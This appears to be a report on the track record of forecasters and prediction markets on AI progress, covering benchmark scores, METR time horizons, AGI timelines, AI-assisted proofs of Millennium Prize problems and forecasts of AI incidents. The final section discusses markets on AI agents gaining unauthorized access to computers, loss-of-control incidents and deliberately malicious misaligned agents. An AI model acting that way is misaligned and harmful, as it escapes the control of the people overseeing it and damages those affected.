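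The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole tournament. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, but if specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, their forecasts will look good when that field happens to be moving fast.

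Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions favored these rules because they were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The rules would not necessarily have predicted the AI surprises. The best MATH score had barely changed in the ten months before Minerva, so extending the trend from those months would also have missed the jump.

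Extrapolating a trend can also predict the right change but date it too late. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extrapolated the recent scores of AI forecasting systems and expected the systems to match superforecasters in late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they had probably done so by the middle of that year, although the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024.

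### The 2025 survey

The best result for a crowd so far comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations of AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results, from an analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

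| Measure | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
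| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The crowd was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but based that on a result of 66.3%, which was later corrected. Against the corrected figure, the forecast was off by nearly 13 points.

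Part of the Cybench error came from the survey itself. The organisers gave 35% as the best score to date, not knowing that an American government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, still 10 points too low. Some also reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

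The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the benchmark, up from the previous best of 2%. By the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. But two-thirds of the ranked forecasters (275 of 413) answered afterwards, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median of 40% therefore came mostly from people who knew about the jump and only had to predict further progress.

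The crowd's largest proportional error was on revenue, which it underestimated. The question was about annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by twelve. A few respondents may have confused this with revenue for the whole year, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did. The survey's outdated starting figure mattered more. It was $4.7 billion, based on an August number for OpenAI, but the correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated one accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was almost fivefold.

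### Whether crowds can now forecast benchmarks

The 2025 survey partly supports the view that well-informed crowds have learned to forecast benchmarks well. Respondents correctly predicted large gains on all five benchmarks. Their forecasts were too high on some and too low on others, a clear improvement on 2022, when scores on MATH and MMLU both exceeded almost everything the crowd had thought possible.

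Five benchmarks in a single year are not five independent tests, just as the four probabilities in the 2022 tournament were not independent and could not be multiplied. The respondents also expected fast progress, so they would look good in a fast year whether or not they had any special skill. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, answered before o3 and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. Respondents who expected human-level machines only after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them sooner.

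A more carefully selected group has since done worse on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same people for forecasts every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel aims to replace sweeping claims about AI with forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

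In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecasts were too low, though on such a small test each problem changes the score by almost 7 points.

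The evidence so far suggests that a crowd that follows AI closely can forecast a benchmark score well a year ahead if the score is already rising. Crowds do badly when a benchmark is new or scores on it are close to zero, because there is no trend to work from and the first breakthrough can raise the score most of the way to the maximum.

### Forecasts for 2026

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure that is not capped at 100%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates each system's time horizon by giving software tasks to people and to AI systems. A system with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours indicate how difficult the tasks are, and the system usually works much faster than that.

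The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The paper acknowledges that this result exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two.

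Extrapolating past trends helps show what went wrong with the forecasts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons in its original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to about 3.4 hours by 31 December (1.5 × 2^(8.4/7)), which matches the experts' median forecast. If time horizons doubled every four months, it would grow to about 6.4 hours.

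There were signs by then that the faster rate was the better guess. Early in the year, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* had put 53% on a doubling time below four months and 5% on one above seven. That market is about METR's 50% time horizon, but the two measures have grown at similar rates. The panel's medians match a forecast that extends the long-run trend and ignores the recent acceleration.

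The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. They gave even odds that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, which at seven months each would put the eight-hour mark in the autumn of 2027. For the mark to be reached in 2030 instead, progress would have to slow after 2026 to about one doubling every two and a half years. The medians come from two separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but few trends in the data pointed to such a slowdown.

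Other forecasts were also too low. Late in 2025, traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025) gave a 69% chance that the best 50% time horizon among models released by the end of August would be below 12 hours. In February 2026, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. By early March she considered this far too conservative, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she guessed that the true figure in December would be more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

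Long time horizons are hard to measure. The margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's collection contained few tasks that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and it lists recent models with no published estimate, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A question about the longest published time horizon can therefore resolve to a low figure because METR ran out of hard tasks, and a forecaster who expected slow progress would get an undeservedly good score.

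Cotra also made forecasts that do not depend on a benchmark, naming five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She reviewed them as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). From the easier list, AI had finished a Pokémon game at roughly the speed of a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. It could probably also produce a simple story game from one paragraph of instructions. Nobody had yet shown it organising a child's birthday party from start to finish. Another easier task was to make a four-minute film with a plot, but the only examples that turned up were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. From the harder list, AI had arguably managed one task, a publishable mathematics paper, though people disputed whether it could write up its proofs well enough without help.

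She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks alone is weaker evidence of faster progress. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. By mid-August, 60% of the way through the period, it had completed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, which is only slightly ahead of schedule. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI.

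AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The survey closed in January and its questions refer to the end of December 2026, so no final scores exist yet. The Manifold market on doubling times copies one of the survey's questions.

### Testing a forecast before the event

Many of the most important forecasts concern the 2030s or later. Nobody can score them yet, but researchers can track how they change. If a forecaster uses her information well, her probability today should equal the probability she expects, on average, to hold tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

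A sound forecast may move a lot, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average. Suppose a forecaster says 20% today and is waiting for a test result that has a one-in-four chance of raising her forecast to 40%. Otherwise, she has to drop to about 13%, because 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 13.3 = 20. If she would drop only to 18%, her average forecast after the test is 23.5%, and she should say 23.5% now.

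A forecaster can make a single large revision without failing this test. A forecast of 10% can later rise to 50%, but this should happen at most one time in five, since otherwise the event would occur more than 10% of the time. A long run of small revisions in one direction can also be sound. The estimated chance of an accident before the end of the year should fall slightly each day that passes without one, and rise sharply in the rare case that one happens. The test measures the average revision over many forecasts, counting size as well as direction.

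Until an event happens, sound forecasts of its date should on average move later. Suppose that at the end of 2022 a forecaster thought an event was equally likely to happen in each of the next twenty years. Her median date would be the end of 2032. If five years then passed with no event and no other news, the remaining fifteen years would still be equally likely, and her median would move to the middle of 2035. Forecast dates that keep moving earlier are therefore a stronger sign of a problem than they first appear.

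### Dates for artificial general intelligence

Published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have mostly moved earlier. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that its researchers drafted mainly with language models, collects several examples. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the forecast time until AGI had fallen from about fifty years to about five by 2025.

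The AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months.

A reader in 2023 who had noticed the trend and guessed that the dates would keep falling would have been right, which at face value looks like a failed test. Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement among surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power strengthens the case for earlier dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because all these forecasters were reacting to the same few AI systems. If ChatGPT and its successors were a real surprise, even sound methods would all have moved to earlier dates at once, so the apparent errors may share a single cause.

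Respondents have also changed between surveys, and their answers depend on the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same definition can shift the median by ten to fifteen years, as much as the whole change between 2022 and 2023.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids both problems by asking the same people the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's estimates barely changed, though across the panel 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by as much. The averages moved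 in the expected direction, but only slightly and over only nine months.

The drift in AGI forecasts, together with the benchmark record, gives some reason to suspect that forecasters respond too slowly to progress in AI. If they do, a typical published date for AGI is more likely to move earlier than later at its next revision. The evidence doesn't show how far the date is likely to move, and the drift could stop at any time. A steady forecast isn't necessarily a good one either, since someone who ignores all news will never change their forecast.

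The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters said 80% and 2047. The experts' figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though news reports could easily shorten them to "experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, interpolating between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Questions that depend on what a panel will later believe are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after a reader found an error in how it had framed one.

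Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median date of 2030 for machines that beat humans at everything, which is if anything a harder target. The twenty-year gap between the two groups is larger than the 13 years by which AI researchers moved their date for such machines between 2022 and 2023. Short-term scores offer little help in choosing between the two groups. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought various long-term disasters were. The tournament's next large batch of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

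## What crowds expected before sudden AI advances

Forecasters can extend the trend in benchmark scores, which usually rise in steps, but a famous open problem in mathematics has no such trend, so they have to guess from indirect signs when it will be solved. In autumn 2026, AI helped solve two of the most famous open problems, years before the dates in most public forecasts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

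In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. The conjecture limits how much a standard estimate of the number of primes can differ from the true count. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, including this one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

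Metaculus forecasters had expected a much later date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduced the site's forecast of about 2035 from just before the announcement. The forecast had been in the 2040s in July and later still the previous November. On the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance. On a related question, 21 forecasters gave a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Metaculus forecasts had moved about 25 years earlier in twelve months but were still about nine years too late.

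Part of the movement came after OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" on 6 October. The full hypothesis puts every non-trivial zero on the line where the real part is 1/2. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, explains that OpenAI's strongest version shows only that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had not expected even this. But Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the result, said on 22 October that it was "too early to say" whether it would help with the full problem. About ten days after the release, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, suggested "maybe 2050" for the full problem.

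OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Two readings of the Metaculus forecast, four months apart, are too few to tell how much each result moved it.

### What the expert panel and Manifold expected

A year earlier, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, any of the Millennium problems (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The table compares the experts' answers with those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

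| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

Mayland's low figure for 2027 mostly reflected the question's rules rather than expectations about AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. The proofs of September and November 2026 come too late, so the question should settle as No for 2027 even though AI did what the panel had in mind. For the same reason, the 2030 figure is mainly a forecast of what AI would publish by the end of 2028.

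The experts' shorter-range forecasts are close to what the historical rate of solutions would suggest without considering AI. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the institute chose them. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that many of the experts with low forecasts cited this history. These experts also argued that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a mathematician's whole career. Experts with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half.

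Manifold traders were more optimistic, but their estimates differed between markets. In July 2025, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%, with 173 traders and a rule that the AI had to produce the whole argument itself. At the same time, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029, with 46 traders. If both markets settled by the same rules, someone could have bought Yes in the first for 31 and No on those years in the second for 45, paying 76 in total for a guaranteed 100. But few people will lock up play money for over four years to collect that profit.

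Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* implied a 14% chance of a proof in October 2025. If the chance of a proof is assumed constant over time, Metaculus's median of 2059 implied only 4% or 6%, depending on whether "by 2028" includes that year. By February 2026 the Manifold figure had risen to 25%, most of it for a proof by people and AI working together. The chance of success before 2027 in a broader Manifold market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, also rose, from 13% in December 2025 to 29% by April 2026. Manifold's traders were closer to the truth than Metaculus, although the Riemann market had only 16 of them.

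Manifold did less well on Navier–Stokes because traders were focused on the wrong company. Hassabis's remark had prompted the Manifold market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, which stood at 13% in March 2026. The market covered only that team, so its price would have been too low as an estimate of the chance that anyone would solve the problem.

### What a median of 2035 implied

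A median date of 2035 implies a 50% chance of a proof by then. The chance of a proof in the next twelve months depends on how the forecaster spreads that probability over time, and the simplest assumption is a constant rate. In mid-November the median was about 8.7 years away, so at a constant rate the chance of a year without a proof was 0.5^(1/8.7), or about 92%, and the chance of a proof within the year was about 8%. The same calculation gives 1% for the rest of 2026 and 0.15% for a single week.

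Forecasters seem to believe that an AI has roughly the same chance each year of solving a Millennium Prize problem, until one does. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for an AI working alone to solve any of these problems or show that it is undecidable. Its forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, close to the 23% that a constant rate with the same median would give.

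The yearly probability is a fairer test of the crowd's forecast than the weekly one, because the event was unlikely in any given week and critics could pick out this week only afterward. Someone who gives an 8% chance to each of a dozen unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so a single proof within the year does not discredit a forecast of 2035. It counts more heavily against July's forecast, since a median of 2045, for example, would imply a yearly chance below 4%.

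### Bad luck, stale forecasts and bias

If the Riemann hypothesis were the only case, bad luck could explain the whole miss. A few people expected a proof in 2026, but they may have been lucky too. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. He accepted even odds, though a sceptic should have been willing to offer far better ones. An online story from July 2026 put the proof on 21 November, one day after the actual date. In the same story, the AI overturns Gödel's theorem the following February.

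Some of the forecasts were also old. Zvi warns that many Metaculus members do not update their forecasts, so the crowd's real view was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. A median can stay the same even when many forecasters change their minds. If 11 of 21 forecasters entered 2045 in the spring and never came back, the median would still be 2045 even if the other ten now said 2027. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

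On the question about an AI working alone, the Metaculus median barely changed. It was August 2035 in August 2025, from 18 forecasters, and December 2035 ten months later, from 17. In between, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly well-known problem solved this way. With so few forecasters, the more likely explanation is that most had stopped checking the question, though they may have had reasons not to change their forecasts, since the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

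Stale forecasts do not fully explain the surprise, because people who had made fresh forecasts were also surprised. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. "Additional" suggests that they answered after the Navier–Stokes proof in September, so the forecast covered four months at most. This implies at least a 27% chance per year for the five remaining problems together, or about 6% for each if they are equally likely to be solved. Metaculus implied a similar figure, 8%, for Riemann. Tao's date of 2050 was also a fresh opinion, and it was later than the crowd's.

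A single event can't show whether the forecasters were unlucky or biased, but earlier misses suggest bias. Both groups in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament had put the chance of AI winning olympiad gold below 10%, and the first Hypermind forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low. All these tasks have answers that a computer or an examiner can check, so AI developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. The experts who called Millennium problems a different kind of challenge had a sensible argument, but they gave the olympiad result too little weight because of it.

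However, the misses are not independent, and low forecasts have often been right. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) asked about success before July 2025. The crowd of 73 put the chance at 1%, and no AI succeeded. The record supports the view that crowds are moderately biased toward late dates in mathematics and similar fields, but not that AI advances always come earlier than forecast.

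### Prices that rose too far

Crowds can also believe too readily in a breakthrough. In summer 2023, researchers in South Korea announced LK-99, a material they said conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. The market probability that other laboratories would confirm this reached the 40s and 50s on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, then fell to between 5% and 10% as replication attempts failed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023).

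Scott Alexander argues that 45% was unreasonable because the best physicists he knew were sceptical throughout and prices followed media excitement. The failed replication alone does not prove this. On Manifold, the largest No bets came from superforecasters and traders with strong records, while the largest Yes bets came from people without one. Alexander chose these traders after the outcome was known, but their positions were public at the time.

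The error persisted because too few sceptics had money in accounts they could bet from. Alexander made about $30 by betting on No and wanted to stake more on Kalshi, but the transfer to his account took too long. When a claim excites the public for a few weeks, buyers arrive faster than people who can judge it.

The Riemann proof set off a similar rush in betting on the "P versus NP" problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Real-money traders had given about a 5% chance that somebody would settle it before 2028. Within a week of the proof, the price was above 50%, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Zvi quotes. Zvi thought that 5% had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) notes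 that the problem was still unsolved on 27 November.

A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:19 to 1:1. The Riemann proof could justify that move only if it was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in one where it is not. A trader might have given a Riemann proof by November a 20% chance in the world of faster progress and about 1% in the other, but anyone who had followed the results of September and October should already have thought fast progress likely. A sound price of 5% should later reach 50% at most one time in ten. Either the price was out of date before the proof or traders overreacted to it, and quite possibly both.

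The prices for different deadlines suggest that some buyers suspected a laboratory already had a proof and was about to publish it. Traders put the chance of a verified solution in the 37 days left in 2026 at 16%. If the chance by the end of 2027 was 50%, the chance during 2027 was only about 5% for every 37 days. Ordinary research would not easily explain why the chance was three times as high in the first 37 days.

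### Checking a forecast before relying on it

When people made a forecast matters more than when a reader looks it up. On a forecasting site, a reader can check whether the median moved after the last important news. If a forecast about mathematics was the same in October 2026 as in August, it probably contained little information about either Navier–Stokes or quasi-Riemann. On an exchange, the last price may be weeks old, so recent trades and standing offers are a better guide.

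The number of people shown beside a forecast usually includes those who answered once and left, so a count of those active in the past month would be more useful. Prieto's work on the Metaculus tournament suggested that around 30 forecasters may be enough to get most of the benefit of a crowd, but the Riemann and Millennium questions often had only about 20 in total. Disagreement between similar questions, like the 24-point gap between the two Manifold markets, is another warning sign. One larger crowd gave a much higher probability than the rest. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had 182 forecasters and closed to new forecasts at 58%.

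A forecast is harder to compare with a trend when there is no score to extrapolate, but a reader can count solved problems instead. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* describes how the October release came from trying a model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt. By one ranking, the model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, or 18%. If the Riemann hypothesis were a tenth as likely to be solved in such an attempt as a typical problem on that list, and laboratories made one attempt a month, the chance of a solution within a year would be 1 − 0.982¹², or about 20%, compared with the 8% that Metaculus implied.

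Both assumptions are guesses, and problems that remain unsolved after one attempt are harder on average than those that are solved. A discount to a thirtieth would lower the estimate to 7%. The calculation is useful mainly because a forecaster who says 8% then has to explain how much harder they thought the Riemann hypothesis was than the other problems.

Outsiders also forecast without seeing the newest models. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the dates for that proof. The company began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They had a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after launching the first agents, and published it on 8 September. A member of the public who updated a forecast weekly could have missed the entire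 episode.

The Riemann proof followed a similar course. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before he announced the result. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about it days before the company's shares began trading, and published it the day after trading began. During those days, public forecasts still put a low probability on a proof that already existed.

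A short-term forecast should therefore include the chance that a laboratory already has the result. If that chance is 2%, and the laboratory has a 50% chance of publishing within a week, the forecast for that week rises by one percentage point. For the Riemann hypothesis, that is more than six times the 0.15% weekly chance implied by a median forecast of 2035.

### Correcting for past misses

If a crowd has been too low on similar questions, a reader can raise its forecast. The safest way is to multiply the odds, because multiplying the probability itself can give an answer above 100%. A forecast of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. In general, multiplying the odds by *k* turns a probability *p* into

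*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

| Original forecast | 0.15% | 1% | 8% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After tripling the odds | 0.45% | 3% | 21% | 25% | 43% | 75% |

The correction would have raised the yearly chance of a Riemann proof from 8% to 21%. The proof would still have looked unlikely, but the higher estimate might have led someone whose plans depended on the result to prepare for it.

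The factor of three has to be justified by a record of past forecasts. It would be right if a quarter of the events to which the crowd gave 10% had happened. Suppose a reader finds 20 such forecasts and five came true, when the expected number was two. If the questions are independent, an unbiased crowd would see five or more come true about 4% of the time, so bias is a reasonable conclusion. But suppose the questions fall into four groups of five, and the questions in each group all depend on the same advance. An unbiased crowd would then see five or more come true 34% of the time. Most records on AI are closer to the second case, which is a reason to use a factor below three unless the misses span several years and several kinds of task.

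A fair record also includes the forecasts that turned out well. People remember MATH, the olympiad and Riemann because they were surprises, and a list of surprises will make any crowd look biased. An upward correction based on the benchmark questions in Prieto's tournament would have worsened its forecasts of computing power and paper counts, which were already too high. It would also have worsened several of the 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts, which were close or too high.

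Tripling the odds is riskiest just after a shock, when the crowd may already have corrected its forecast. In the week after the Riemann proof, tripling would have raised the price on P versus NP, which was probably already too high, to 75%. It would have raised LK-99 from 45% to 71%. Tripling also fails when a low forecast reflects the rules of the question. Mayland gave 2% for a Millennium problem by 2027 because the Clay Institute waits two years before recognizing a solution, and progress in AI could not shorten that wait.

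## Forecasting AI incidents and misuse

An AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, can stay hidden for months, whereas a laboratory that proves a famous conjecture announces it within days. Forecasters therefore have to judge both whether something will go wrong and whether anyone will notice and publish it before the question closes. Their record is short and mixed. Some dangers arrived earlier than they expected, and they overestimated at least one.

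### Questions about incidents so far

On several of the questions that have settled, forecasters thought an event unlikely and it did not happen. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus members whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it settled as No. Another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), covered break-ins to other computers reported before 2025. In December 2024, 29 forecasters gave it a 5% chance, and it also settled as No.

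The 5% is higher than it looks, because only about three weeks of the year remained. At a constant rate, 5% in three weeks means a chance of more than 50% in a year. Some forecasters may have entered 5% to mean "very unlikely" without working out what it implied over a longer period.

Manifold's traders have given much higher probabilities to events that are harder to define. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, they estimated the chances of about a dozen kinds of incident, and gave 83% to a deadly self-driving accident with a driver present. They gave 40% to a cybersecurity incident directly attributable to misaligned behaviour by an AI agent, and 46% a month later. Such an incident would count only if somebody demonstrated unambiguously that the system had acted maliciously and on purpose. One user objected that evidence is never that clear, and that people would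 learn more from a No about the person settling the market than about AI.

Another market depended entirely on one person's opinion. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* copied a Forbes columnist's prediction for 2025, and the columnist would also decide whether it had come true. The market stood at 40% in October 2025. One trader wrote that he would gladly have bet it down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and the columnist had not been judging his own prediction, so in his view about half the price reflected how the columnist would rule.

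In May, the 26 traders in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of an incident in 2026 that cost more than $100 million. The seven traders in Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* gave a 21% chance that a company worth over $10 billion would lose more than $1 billion, lose half its market value or become insolvent because of an AI agent it had deployed itself. Most events that met the second market's conditions would also meet the first's, so the prices imply that an incident costing more than $100 million has about a five in six chance of also doing this much damage to a very large company. Large losses are normally much rarer than small ones, so at least one of the prices was probably wrong.

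### OpenAI's risk ratings

Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey, who predicted benchmark results well, also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. Epoch AI reports the median estimates.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
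| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three settled forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The 30% forecast accounts for a little under two-thirds of the total error. But three ratings by one company in one year are closely related, so the score is weak evidence about the crowd's skill.

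Many respondents had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new biological or chemical threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. However, a model could meet the second part of the definition of "high" by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which respondents did not expect in 2025. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher danger, but the same reasoning applied to cybersecurity and autonomy, where the median forecasts were above 50%.

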